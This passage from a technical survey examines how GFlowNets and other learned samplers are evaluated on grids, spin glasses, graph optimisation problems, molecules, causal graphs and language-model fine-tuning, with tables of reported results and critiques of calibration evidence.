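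Younis and colleagues checked the proportions of one trained mixture of four samplers, using a million draws from each sampler on a grid with 1,024 equal peaks. Each sampler covered only scattered peaks, but the weighted mixture covered the peaks almost evenly, with a KL divergence of 0.00015 from the target. This is good evidence that the learned values of Z_k were accurate. However, the divergence is small partly because the peaks hold only 0.74% of the target probability, and even the individual samplers, which missed many peaks, had divergences of only about 0.01. The check also didn't test how the mixture spread the other 99% of its probability among individual cells.

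*Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) measures the whole distribution for a related method on an 81 × 81 grid. A single GFlowNet collapsed onto one of eight peaks, and total variation distance fell steadily as the number of samplers increased. The method had the lowest distance on three of four targets.

### Objects that training never showed

In a large application, the sampler has to assign probabilities to objects that were absent from its training. Atanackovic and Bengio tested this by hiding part of their space of 72,296 graphs. They picked 35 graphs with six nodes and removed each one along with every graph the sampler could build from it, which hid about a tenth of the space. This is harder than hiding graphs at random, because some substructures then never appear in training. The rewards depended on the number of nodes of each colour, the colours of each node's neighbours, or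 cliques (small groups of fully connected nodes).

Networks trained directly on the correct policy predicted it well for hidden graphs, and sometimes had lower overall error than a GFlowNet trained on the whole space. The correct policy already contains information about the hidden rewards, which made this test easier. To find out whether the networks were only memorizing, Atanackovic and Bengio shuffled the rewards among the graphs and computed the correct policy for the shuffled rewards. Networks learned this policy more slowly than the original but faster than they learned random numbers. The construction graph thus gives the flows a pattern that networks can learn, even when the rewards have none.

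GFlowNets trained with balance losses on the visible graphs ranked the hidden ones well overall but often poorly at the top:

| Reward | Rank correlation, all hidden graphs | Rank correlation, top 100 hidden graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Cliques | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Neighbours | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Counting | 0.95 | 0.24 |

These figures are for trajectory balance. On the counting task, a network trained only to predict the reward scored 0.98 and 0.44. Seven of the hidden graphs in that task were optimal. A perfect model would give them an average rank of 3, counting from zero, but the GFlowNet's average was 63. Atanackovic and Bengio point out that rankings also don't measure how much total probability the sampler gives to unseen objects.

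The choice of training data mattered most on the two harder tasks. When trajectories came from a fixed set of graphs instead of the current policy, the learned distribution was sometimes badly wrong, even with no graphs hidden, though the rewards implied by the learned flows stayed accurate. Mixing in even a small share of trajectories from a policy that aimed to sample all graphs equally could worsen the distribution, although it improved the implied rewards. The same change did little harm on grids and bit strings. The kind of exploration that fixes a collapsed grid sampler can therefore worsen calibration on another problem.

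### The limits of enumerable problems

A benchmark with a known answer can show conclusively that a training method fails. Trajectory balance samples exactly in proportion to reward when its loss is zero, yet it repeatedly covered only one of the four corner regions on grids with a few thousand cells. The policy on these grids only has to learn when to move and when to stop, so the failure is more likely due to a shortage of useful training trajectories than to network size. Enumeration also lets researchers test a diagnostic such as FCS before relying on it elsewhere.

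Success on a benchmark small enough to enumerate is weaker evidence of how a sampler will perform on larger spaces, because the sampler can visit most of a small space during training, whereas on 10⁷² graphs it has to generalize from a negligible fraction. The artificial rewards are also unusually regular, with equal peaks in symmetric positions. Some of Younis and colleagues' grids, which have up to about a trillion cells, are too large to enumerate but have a formula for the partition function Z. Researchers can use the formula to check a sampler's estimate of Z, but not to check whether it draws each cell in proportion to its reward.

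Most of the scores above also average over objects, so they can look good even when the sampler draws an object that should be rare far too often, which is the error that matters most for a quantilizer. The largest ratio of P(x) to R(x)/Z would reveal this error, and computing it takes almost no extra work once P(x) is known for every object.

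## Tests on spin glasses and graph optimization problems

Spin glasses and hard graph problems have good solutions scattered with no visible pattern. In most benchmarks with known answers, the reward peaks are in regular positions, so a network can find them all by learning the pattern. On spin glasses and graph problems, a learned sampler must also compete with strong classical algorithms that physicists and computer scientists have developed over decades.

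### Scattered solutions and hard instances

A spin glass is a model of a disordered magnet. Each of its N spins is +1 or −1, and a random coupling J_ij links some pairs. The energy of a configuration σ is

H(σ) = −Σ J_ij σ_i σ_j,

so a positive coupling favours equal spins and a negative one favours opposite spins. At inverse temperature β, the target probability is exp(−βH)/Z. This is sampling in proportion to reward, with R = exp(−βH).

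The couplings can conflict. If each pair among three spins has lower energy when the two differ, at least one pair must still match, and six of the eight configurations tie for the lowest energy. In a large system, such conflicts create many separate low-energy valleys, which are the modes. Methods that flip one spin at a time can get stuck in one valley, as can other chains of small changes.

Many graph problems can be written as a search for the lowest-energy arrangement of spins. The maximum cut problem asks for a division of a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. If each vertex is a spin, this is the same as finding the lowest energy when every linked pair favours opposite spins. In *Dynamical Criticality of a Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo algorithm*, Miyamoto, Ohzeki and Nishikawa (2026) note that adding a strong enough magnetic field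 turns this into the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two. Both problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

Researchers can adjust the difficulty of random instances. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) does this with K-SAT, where each clause states a value for each of K yes-or-no variables and requires at least one of them to match. As the number of clauses per variable rises, the solutions break up into exponentially many separate clusters. Then a few clusters hold most of the solutions, and finally no solutions remain. For K = 4, large random instances typically have solutions up to 9.93 clauses per variable. The best algorithm in the benchmark, a classical local search, stops finding them at about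 9.8.

### Autoregressive networks and the lost mode

An autoregressive network takes the spins in a fixed order and gives the probability of each one given those before it:

P(σ) = P(σ₁) · P(σ₂|σ₁) · … · P(σ_N|σ₁, …, σ_{N−1}).

It resembles a GFlowNet with only one trajectory to each object, so its probability for any configuration is easy to compute exactly. In 2019 physicists began training such networks on spin systems without any data, an approach called the variational autoregressive network. The training minimizes

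E_P[βH(σ) + log P(σ)] = KL(P‖T) − log Z,

where T is the target and the average runs over the network's own draws. This is the reverse KL divergence, the direction that barely penalizes a missing mode.

*Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems* (Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues, 2023) gives the penalty for missing part of the target distribution. If a sampler covers only a region holding a share z of the target probability, and samples that region in the right proportions, the divergence is −log z. Missing one of two equal modes gives a divergence of 0.69, or 0.007 per spin in a system of 100 spins. Missing 90% of the target probability gives only 2.3.

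Training can also get stuck once the sampler has collapsed, because βH(σ) + log P(σ) has the same value for every configuration it draws, so the gradient is zero on average. Ciarella and colleagues stopped training when this quantity varied little between draws, but they point out that a collapsed network also meets this criterion.

A two-mode example shows how the training signal for recovering a mode weakens. The two modes are equally likely under the target, and the sampler matches the target exactly within each. One parameter, the log-odds of the second mode, controls how often the sampler draws from that mode. The table gives the size of the gradient on this parameter for each direction of the divergence.

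| Share of draws in the second mode | KL(sampler‖target) | Its gradient | Gradient of KL(target‖sampler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.007 | 0.499 |
| 0.000001 | 0.69 | 0.00001 | 0.5 |

Minimizing the forward divergence, KL(target‖sampler), pushes the sampler back toward the lost mode, but estimating this divergence directly requires draws from the target. Sequential tempering is meant to produce those draws in stages. The program first draws configurations at a high temperature, where ordinary Monte Carlo works, and fits the network to them. It then lowers the temperature slightly, uses the network to propose new configurations, accepts or rejects them at the new temperature, and refits the network to the resulting sample. It repeats this until it reaches the temperature of interest.

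### Diffusion samplers without data

Diffusion models for images learn from example pictures how to remove noise step by step. A discrete diffusion sampler learns to do the same for yes-or-no variables, using an energy function instead of examples. A fixed process flips variables at random until nothing of the original object remains, and a network learns to run this process backward from pure noise. At each step, the network computes a probability for every variable and draws all the variables at once.

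Many paths through the noise end at the same object, so nobody can compute its exact probability under the sampler. *A Diffusion Model Framework for Unsupervised Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) introduced DiffUCO, which minimizes an upper bound on the reverse KL divergence. The bound compares probabilities of complete paths, much as trajectory balance does, with the noise process serving as the backward policy. Because the objective is still based on reverse KL, DiffUCO favors a few modes, as the variational autoregressive network does.

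Training with DiffUCO's loss also requires keeping every denoising step in memory. Sanokowski, Berghammer and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Discrete Diffusion Samplers*, developed two alternatives that allow more steps. One minimizes the reverse KL divergence with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The other approximates the forward KL divergence by reweighting the sampler's own paths. It needs no samples from the target distribution, but it can't correct for modes that the paths never reach.

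### Correcting the draws

Users can correct an imperfect sampler if they know how likely it was to produce each draw. Importance weighting gives a draw x the weight

w(x) = R(x) / P(x),

so objects that the sampler draws too often count for less in any average. The mean weight estimates Z. The alternative is a Metropolis step, which uses the sampler to propose a new object x′ and moves there from x with probability

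min(1, [R(x′) · P(x)] / [R(x) · P(x′)]).

Sanokowski and colleagues extended both corrections to diffusion samplers by using path probabilities in these formulas. Both corrections give the right answer with enough draws if the sampler can reach every object with positive reward.

The number of draws needed can be impractically large. The sampler in the last row of the table draws the second mode once in a million times, so 1,000 draws have a 99.9% chance of missing it. The weights are then all equal, as they would be under perfect sampling, but the estimate of Z is half the true value. If the mode does appear once, that draw gets about a million times the weight of any other and almost entirely determines the result.

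The Metropolis step performs no better. A chain in the first mode needs about a million proposals before one lands in the second mode. It accepts that proposal, but then needs another million or so to leave. Until the first crossing, it accepts every proposal. Ciarella and colleagues warn that a collapsed network can keep a high acceptance rate for this reason.

A sampler that covers everything but is slightly wrong everywhere fails in the opposite way, because the chain rejects almost every proposal. A divergence of 0.1 per variable adds up to 25 for 250 variables, so weights are typically off by a factor of around exp(25), or 70 billion. The divergence per variable has to shrink as the system grows for the correction to stay practical.

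### Success on easy systems, failure on colouring

Ciarella and colleagues produced both failures. They began with the simplest ferromagnet, in which any two spins have lower energy when they agree. At low temperature it has two modes, one with most spins up and one with most spins down. A network trained on good samples learned both modes, but in large systems reverse-KL training nearly always learned only one, unless the researchers built the symmetry between up and down into the network.

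Ciarella and colleagues next tested a two-dimensional spin glass on a 10 × 10 grid. With sequential tempering and 100,000 training configurations, the network's energy and entropy matched the true values, so it had not collapsed. At β = 1.5, the corrected sampler took about 0.001 seconds to produce an independent configuration, compared with 0.12 seconds for single-spin moves. Training took about five minutes at each temperature. The team believed the system was too small to be really hard, since a classical algorithm quickly found its lowest energy.

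The hard test was to colour a random graph of 250 nodes with ten colours so that each node differs from all of its roughly 40 neighbours. Lower temperatures penalize neighbours of the same colour more heavily. Below a temperature of about 0.18, methods that recolour one node at a time take exponentially long to sample this problem.

The learned samplers failed well above that temperature. Networks trained by maximum likelihood, even on perfect samples, proposed colourings with too many conflicts, and their acceptance rate fell exponentially as the temperature dropped. By a temperature of 0.5, training on 100,000 configurations no longer gave a workable acceptance rate. Larger networks overfitted. Networks trained on the reverse KL divergence kept the right energy down to a temperature of 0.3 and a good acceptance rate, but their entropy fell quickly. The chain accepted proposals without leaving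 the small part of the space that the network had learned.

*Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks* (Ghio, Dandi and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation for sampler failures that doesn't depend on imperfect training. All three kinds of sampler must repeatedly infer a finished object from a noisy or partly filled-in version. In some models, the best known inference algorithms get stuck on a wrong estimate over a range of noise levels. A sampler whose path crosses that range fails even if its network is as good as those algorithms.

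In the solved glassy models, there is a band of temperatures where ordinary Monte Carlo works and the learned samplers do not. The theory also predicts that, in some problems where a signal is hidden in noise, the learned samplers tolerate more noise than Monte Carlo can.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

One response was to make single-spin moves between the network's proposals. In *On the performance of machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo*, Del Bono, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zamponi (2025) analysed sequential tempering exactly on the simple ferromagnet, with and without these moves. Their later experiments on hard systems confirmed that the moves matter.

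Del Bono, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zamponi (2025) tested their method, Global Annealing, on three-dimensional spin glasses in *Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization*. Global Annealing is sequential tempering with 15 sweeps of single-spin moves after each network proposal. Without these sweeps, it almost never found the lowest energy on a hard instance. They compared it with simulated annealing, which lowers the temperature while flipping single spins, and population annealing, which cools many copies together and duplicates the low-energy ones.

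Global Annealing beat simulated annealing on both 1,000-spin instances used to compare them. It was slower than population annealing on most of 200 instances, partly because of training time, but did better on some of the hardest. It was clearly faster than population annealing on ten instances with 2,744 spins. Global Annealing took under 3,000 seconds on its slowest instance, while population annealing took more than 2,000 seconds on its fastest.

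These results are good evidence that a learned sampler can speed up optimization, though the advantage at the larger size was measured on only ten instances. A run counted as a success if it reached the lowest energy found by any run, which may not be the true minimum for the larger systems.

There is much less evidence on sampling. On one hard instance, the team measured how similar pairs of configurations were at each temperature and compared the results with those of a much longer reference run. Simulated annealing found the minimum, but its distribution was wrong at every temperature. Global Annealing's distribution was wrong at intermediate temperatures but close to the reference at low ones, where population annealing gave the peaks the wrong relative weights. Del Bono and colleagues say that how effective Global Annealing is as a sampler remains an open question.

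Miyamoto and colleagues tested sampling directly on random graphs where each spin has three neighbours. For each graph, they trained an autoregressive network on nearly independent draws from parallel tempering, a classical method that swaps configurations between temperatures. With enough training data, the corrected sampler needed over 100 times fewer steps to produce an independent configuration than a sampler using single-spin moves.

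In a system ten times as large, the learned sampler needs about six times as many steps and single-spin moves need about ten times as many, but the learned sampler also needs about thirty times as much training data. Miyamoto and colleagues conclude that, for large enough systems, producing this data will take longer than running single-spin moves.

Their results also show that estimates based on the average acceptance rate were sometimes too optimistic by a few orders of magnitude, because an average can hide the worst cases. With 2,048 training configurations and 128 spins, only 5% of graphs had an acceptance rate below one in 10,000, but these graphs dominated the overall relaxation time.

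The results probably differ from those on colouring because of the kind of problem rather than better networks. This system enters its glassy phase gradually, whereas the colouring problem has an abrupt transition, and Ghio and colleagues identified problems of that class as hard for learned samplers.

Skenderi and colleagues found a similar split among neural networks that search for a single solution instead of sampling. On 3-SAT with up to 256 variables, the better network solved 92% of the solvable instances, and the best classical search solved almost all of them. On 4-SAT, where solutions form clusters typical of abrupt transitions, the better network solved 67% and the best classical search 95%. The networks fell further behind on larger instances, so their success on small or easy instances is a poor guide to their performance on large or hard ones.

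### Flow networks on graph problems

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Let the Flows Tell*, trained GFlowNets on four NP-hard graph problems. For independent sets, each action adds a vertex and rules out its neighbours, so the result is always valid. The log-reward is the size of the set divided by a temperature. They trained a single network on many graphs, and it works on new ones without retraining.

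These are the results on graphs of 800 to 1,200 vertices, compared with the best classical solver. The times cover the whole test set and exclude training.

| Problem | Flow network | Classical solver | Shortfall | Flow network time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum independent set | 37.5 | 43.2 | 13% | 4 min | 124 min |
| Maximum clique | 31.4 | 33.9 | 7% | 5 min | 17 min |
| Minimum dominating set (smaller is better) | 110.3 | 103.8 | 6% | 32 min | 14 min |
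| Maximum cut | 2,865 | 2,915 | 2% | 21 min | 65 min |

The flow network beat nearly all the other learned methods in the comparison. It found worse solutions than the solvers on every problem and was also slower on dominating sets. *Neural Tractability via Structure* (2025) later retrained the flow network with a changed architecture and up to 50 passes through the data instead of 20, to find out how well it could do.

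In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) ran an independent comparison of classical and learned methods on maximum independent set. The classical solver ReduMIS had one processor thread and up to 24 hours. The flow network had a high-end graphics processor and up to 96 hours, including training, and DiffUCO could use several such processors. They also tested a greedy rule that always adds the vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours. The table gives average set sizes, using the best of 20 attempts for the greedy rule and the learned methods.

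| Graphs | Greedy | ReduMIS | Flow network | DiffUCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 vertices, 100 neighbours each on average | 60.6 | 66.6 | 60.9 | 63.6 |
| Random, 3,000 vertices, 100 neighbours each on average | 183.6 | 201.5 | 184.0 | 194.1 |
| Structured hard instances, 800–1,200 vertices | 39.2 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 38.9 |

For the random graphs, DiffUCO had to use a model trained on other kinds of graph, which makes its scores there more impressive. Training the learned methods on graphs much larger than 3,000 vertices exceeded the limits, while ReduMIS handled graphs with a million vertices.

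Wu and colleagues then found that, on most of the denser random graphs, the flow network picked a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours in over 85% of steps, so it had largely learned the greedy rule. Like that rule, it can't undo a bad early choice, whereas ReduMIS keeps removing and replacing vertices. Adding a local search afterwards improved the flow network's sets, but ReduMIS's were still better.

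Newer diffusion samplers came closer to classical solvers. On hard graphs of 800 to 1,200 vertices, Sanokowski and colleagues' reverse-KL diffusion sampler found independent sets averaging 40.0 vertices, or 42.1 when keeping the best of 150 draws per graph. The general-purpose solver Gurobi, limited to two minutes per graph, averaged 42.5. On large maximum-cut problems, the diffusion samplers beat Gurobi, which had run out of time.

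The forward-KL version usually had a lower average but gained more from repeated draws. On maximum clique, it found cliques with an average size of 18.4, compared with 18.9 for the reverse-KL version, but both reached about 19.1 with 150 draws, the same as Gurobi. This is consistent with the expectation that forward-KL training covers more solutions, though set sizes are only indirect evidence of this.

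### Good solutions and correct distributions

An optimizer needs to find only one good mode, so these scores are weak evidence of calibration. An exact sampler can even score below a sampler that always returns the same largest set, because slightly smaller sets may be so numerous that the exact sampler mostly draws those.

Zhang and colleagues expected their flow networks to find diverse solutions, but measured only solution quality and time. They also used the forward-looking loss. Da Silva and colleagues later showed that this loss can reach zero at the wrong distribution if the flows into finished objects are unconstrained. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) checks the distribution of a newer diffusion method only on regular lattices from physics, where a classical algorithm supplies reliable samples. On graph problems, it compares solution values with Gurobi's.

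| Study | Problems | Measured the distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Ciarella and colleagues | Ferromagnet, spin glass, colouring | Yes |
| Miyamoto and colleagues | Spins on random graphs | Yes |
| Del Bono and colleagues | Three-dimensional spin glasses | On one instance; otherwise lowest energy |
| Sanokowski and colleagues | Graph problems, magnetic lattice | On the lattice only |
| *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* | Graph problems, magnetic lattices | On the lattices only |
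| Zhang and colleagues | Graph problems | No, solution quality |
| Wu and colleagues | Maximum independent set | No, solution quality |
| Skenderi and colleagues | K-SAT, colouring | No, share of instances solved |

Methods can rank very differently on the two measures, as Sanokowski and colleagues' lattice test shows. They used a 24 × 24 ferromagnet at its critical temperature, for which the exact energy and entropy are known. DiffUCO, the second-best method on most of the graph problems, collapsed to predicting the same value for every spin, so the researchers left it out of the results. The forward-KL version, usually the worst of the three on average solution quality, came closest to the exact values. But its effective sample size was only about 1%, meaning that 1,000 of its draws gave about as much information as ten from a perfect sampler.

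## Molecules, causal graphs and language models

Practical uses of flow networks mostly involve spaces that nobody can enumerate and no classical solver covers. Studies of molecules, causal graphs and generated text therefore report measurable quantities, such as the rewards of the best objects and how much those objects differ. Researchers usually infer from these figures whether the sampler draws objects in the right proportions.

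### Molecules and biological sequences

In the standard molecule task, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, the sampler joins up to eight building blocks from a library of 105, which allows more than 10¹⁶ molecules. The reward comes from a neural network that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a target protein.

Chemists compare molecules by Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number that either has. Bengio and colleagues go through the high-reward molecules and count a new mode whenever a molecule's similarity to every earlier mode is below a threshold. The count depends on the order in which they go through the molecules. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, B has similarity 0.8 to both A and C, and A and C have similarity 0.5. There is one mode if B comes first, but two if A does. The procedure also does not check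 whether low-reward molecules lie between two modes.

Studies of biological sequences define modes differently. In *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024), a mode is a member of a fixed list of promising sequences in one task and any sequence above a reward threshold in three others. A stricter count for those three includes only local maxima, which are sequences that score higher than their close variants.

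There is little direct evidence about calibration on molecules. Bengio and colleagues could not practically compute a molecule's exact probability. Their training loss also did not converge, which they attribute to the size of the space. The bounds in the section on proofs depend on a small loss, so they provide little information about this sampler.

The evidence for diversity is better. Bengio and colleagues found that, with equal compute, their sampler produced better and more varied molecules than the methods they compared it with. *Cell Morphology-Guided Small Molecule Generation with GFlowNets* (2024) compared 10,000 molecules from each trained model, using a reward based on how cells look after treatment. The flow network's average reward was similar to that of soft actor-critic, an entropy-regularized reinforcement learning algorithm, but its top candidates were more varied and it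 found many more modes. *SynFlowNet* (2024) also reports high diversity and molecules from new regions of chemical space, using a model that builds molecules through chemical reactions so that chemists can make them.

*GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023), a review favourable to the method, acknowledges that flow networks do not always find the highest-scoring candidates. An outside comparison, *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025), found that they produce diverse molecules but use reward evaluations less efficiently. It points out that flow-network studies evaluate 100,000 to 300,000 molecules, which would be impractical if the reward came from a slow physical simulation.

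Diversity can also be a sign of poor training, because a sampler that has learned little also produces varied molecules. Niu and colleagues trained four methods to design molecules that inhibit the protein JNK3. Munchausen DQN produced the most diverse top 100 molecules, but their average reward was almost the lowest of the four. A diversity score is therefore informative only alongside the rewards.

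Niu and colleagues computed the exact total variation distance between the sampler and its target on four sequence tasks small enough to allow it, two on DNA and two on molecules simplified to short sequences. Adding a local search for high-reward objects helped training find modes faster, but it worsened the fit to the target on three of the four tasks. This agrees with the RNA results of Lei and colleagues, where extra exploration found more modes that the finished sampler seldom produced.

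### Why the best objects can come up too rarely

Jang and colleagues found that a flow network can undersample good objects it has already discovered if training leaves out some of the routes to them. When an object has many routes and training covers only a few, the network learns only part of the object's reward.

In their example, object A has reward 1 and three routes, and object B has reward ½ and one route. Training has covered one route to each. If the backward policy divides A's reward equally among its routes, the observed route to A gets ⅓ and the route to B gets ½. A network that puts no probability on the unseen routes then draws A 40% of the time instead of the correct 67%, even though its loss on the observed routes is zero. Drawing more samples from this policy doesn't help, because it never takes the missing routes.

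To fix this, Jang and colleagues train the backward policy to assign as much probability as possible to the routes already in memory. A's observed route then carries the full reward of 1, and the sampler draws A twice as often as B, as it should. Each object's total reward stays the same, so the ideal distribution doesn't change. They also proved an error bound that tightens as the observed routes carry more of the target probability. But moving flow between an object's routes can't account for objects that training has never found. If those hold half of the target probability, the bound on total variation distance is still at least 0.5.

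On a grid with 16 positions along each of three dimensions, the method found all the modes in each of three runs and approached the target distribution faster than the usual backward policies. This is evidence of better calibration. With molecules, it found more modes than the other flow losses and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its top 100 molecules had a higher average score with similar diversity. These molecule results concern only the quality and variety of the best molecules found. Jang and colleagues caution that favouring known routes could reduce diversity on problems that need a lot of exploration.

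### Causal graphs

A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables influence which others. Data often fit several graphs equally well. For example, a correlation between two variables may be consistent with an arrow in either direction. Deleu argues that choosing one of these graphs arbitrarily could lead to unsafe decisions, so a sampler should represent the whole posterior, which is the probability of each graph given the data. This tests a sampler more strictly than molecule design does, because the probabilities themselves are the required output.

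On small graphs, researchers can score every graph and normalize the scores to get the exact posterior. They can compare this with the sampler's exact probabilities, which they compute by dynamic programming. Deleu made this comparison for graphs and later for graphs together with the strengths of their arrows. Researchers also compare the probability of each arrow, which is easier to estimate but less informative. Suppose the posterior gives probability ½ to a graph with two particular arrows and ½ to a graph with neither. A sampler that includes each arrow independently half the time gets both arrow probabilities right, but its total variation distance from the posterior is 0.5.

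For larger graphs, Deleu used simulated data on 20 variables, where the graph that generated the data is known. Two standard scores measure how far the sampled graphs are from that graph and how well their arrow probabilities identify its arrows. Neither score measures agreement with the posterior, because a sampler that always returned the generating graph would score perfectly even if the data left many other graphs plausible.

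Niu and colleagues show how the evidence thins out as graphs grow:

| Variables | Possible graphs | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 29,000 | Exact total variation distance |
| 10 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | Reward and diversity of the top 100, flow-consistency test |
| 15 | 2 × 10³⁵ | Reward and diversity of the top 100, flow-consistency test |

With five variables, Niu and colleagues' policy-gradient method came closest to the target, and adding local search worsened the fit. With ten variables, only two of the four main methods did well on the flow-consistency test, although all four had similar diversity. Niu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all the methods modelled the distribution appropriately. They also wrongly treat the test result as an unbiased estimate of total variation distance. The test used 32 sets of 128 graphs, or about 4,000 of the 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs.

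Their target also differed from the posterior. They used a standard score that measures, on a logarithmic scale, how well a graph explains the data. The reward was a graph's improvement in this score over the empty graph, divided by the generating graph's improvement and raised to the power 10. A graph with 90% of the generating graph's improvement therefore has reward 0.35, so the generating graph should appear 2.9 times as often. If the generating graph's improvement were 100, the posterior would make it exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the other graph. A perfect sampler for this reward would therefore spread probability across graphs far more evenly than the data justify.

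### Fine-tuning language models

A language model can serve as the forward policy of a flow network. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word, and a special stop action ends the text. Each text has a single trajectory, so the backward policy is trivial. Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, use the log-reward

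log R(x) = κ log P_ref(x) + λ S(x),

where P_ref is a fixed copy of the original model, S is the task score, and κ and λ set their relative weights. The first term keeps the text well formed.

Wang and colleagues found that this training collapses in two ways. In prefix collapse, the entropy of the early tokens drops sharply, so outputs that differ at the end share nearly identical beginnings. In length bias, the model produces texts that are systematically too short or too long.

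They traced both problems partly to feedback that arrives only at the end of a text. A few high-reward texts dominate the updates, which keep reinforcing the openings those texts share. Reward-based replay makes this worse by training repeatedly on the same few successes.

Subtrajectory balance gives feedback at every token, but it caused a different failure. Its terms include the probability of stopping at both ends of each segment, and the network can lower the loss by shifting those probabilities instead of choosing better tokens. On an arithmetic task, the average log-probability of stopping fell to about −80, and only 23% of the outputs were correct. Using only segments that begin at the start of the text brought accuracy back to nearly 100%, which supports this explanation.

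The proposed repair has two parts, RapTB and SubM. RapTB keeps trajectory balance and adds a weaker loss at each opening of a text. It credits an opening with rewards found later in the same text. For example, if the task is to reach 24, "6 ×" gets credit when the model goes on to write "6 × 4". SubM selects texts to keep for replay by balancing their rewards, their differences from one another and the spread of their lengths.

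In the main test, a model with a billion parameters completed partial molecules written as text, with a drug-likeness score as the task reward:

| Training | Valid outputs | Average score | Structural diversity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 99.8% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 3.1 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 32.8% | 0.76 | 0.84 | 8.4 |
| RapTB | 99.6% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 6.1 |
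| Trajectory balance + SubM | 99.6% | 0.84 | 0.89 | 6.6 |
| RapTB + SubM | 98.8% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 7.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of replayed examples, since adding SubM to ordinary trajectory balance gave almost the same score and diversity as the full repair. PPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt) produced little or no diversity, and their average scores, 0.60 and 0.66, were lower than every flow method's. They evidently converged on mediocre molecules, so this experiment doesn't compare proportional sampling with successful maximization.

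When the length limit rose from 10 to 15 tokens, 86% of the valid molecules from trajectory balance had at most five tokens and 1% had more than ten. With the full repair, 9% had at most five and 70% had more than ten. Wang and colleagues count the extra length as an improvement, but nobody computed how long the molecules should be under the target distribution. The results therefore show that the sampler can produce longer molecules, but not whether it produces them in the right proportion.

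The arithmetic task allows a closer check, because the program can list all roughly 6,400 expressions that equal 24. In the table, "exact list" means that training replayed solutions from this list.

| Replay | Loss | Distinct solutions found | KL(sampler‖target) | KL(target‖sampler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By reward | Trajectory balance | 5 | 1.30 | 11.4 |
| By reward | RapTB | 247 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
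| SubM | Trajectory balance | 642 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| SubM | RapTB | 1,337 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Exact list | Trajectory balance | 5,198 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Exact list | RapTB | 5,221 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The full repair found twice as many solutions as SubM with trajectory balance but scored worse on KL(target‖sampler), which penalizes missing modes. The reported divergences also appear to measure something coarser than the probabilities of whole expressions. If all 6,400 solutions have equal weight, a sampler confined to 642 of them has a KL(sampler‖target) of at least log 10, or about 2.3, but the reported value is 0.18. The divergences may compare token frequencies, which can match even when most solutions are missing.

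RapTB also shifts the optimum slightly. Because it credits openings with later rewards, the added loss is generally not zero at the exact target, so minimizing the total loss can pull the sampler away from it. Wang and colleagues prove that the trajectory-balance loss at the shifted optimum is at most the added loss at the target, and this bound shrinks as they give the added term less weight.

### Matching rewards in reasoning

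In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied trajectory balance to models that write long solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They started from a target proportional to P_ref(y) · exp(βr), where r is the reward for answer y and β is 15. A small network estimates the partition function Z for each question.

They then changed the loss to make training stable on answers of up to 8,000 tokens. For an answer with n tokens, the new loss is the square of

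log Z + (1/n) log P(y) − βr̂ − (1/n) log P_ref(y),

multiplied by a clipped importance weight. The reward r̂ measures how far an answer's reward lies above or below the average for eight answers to the same question, in standard deviations.

These changes alter the target. Setting the squared expression to zero gives

P(y) = P_ref(y) · exp(n(βr̂ − log Z)),

so the factor that reweights an answer grows exponentially with its length. If training multiplies the probability of a correct 1,000-token answer by 10, it should multiply that of an equally good 2,000-token answer by 100. The target also depends on the other answers in the group. A correct answer has r̂ of about 1 when half the group is correct but about 2.5 when it is the only correct one. The trained model therefore doesn't aim for a fixed distribution in proportion to reward, even in theory.

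The method did improve accuracy, measured as the average percentage of correct answers over 16 attempts per problem:

| Model and test | FlowRL | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, six mathematics tests | 48.4 | 43.3 | 38.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, six mathematics tests | 35.6 | 32.0 | 32.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, LiveCodeBench programming test | 37.4 | 35.1 | 32.8 |

FlowRL didn't lead on every test. For example, the larger model did better with PPO on two of the six mathematics tests. To measure diversity, Zhu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate how much the solutions to competition problems differed, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. They interpret this as confirming mode coverage. The ratings are evidence of more varied solutions, but they don't measure how many of the valid approaches the model covers or how often it should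 use each one.

### Whether maximizing expected reward must cause collapse

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse follows from the objective itself, even with perfect exploration. Their model has a fixed set of outcomes, and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward. Write p_i for the probability of outcome i and a_i for its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Then

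d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

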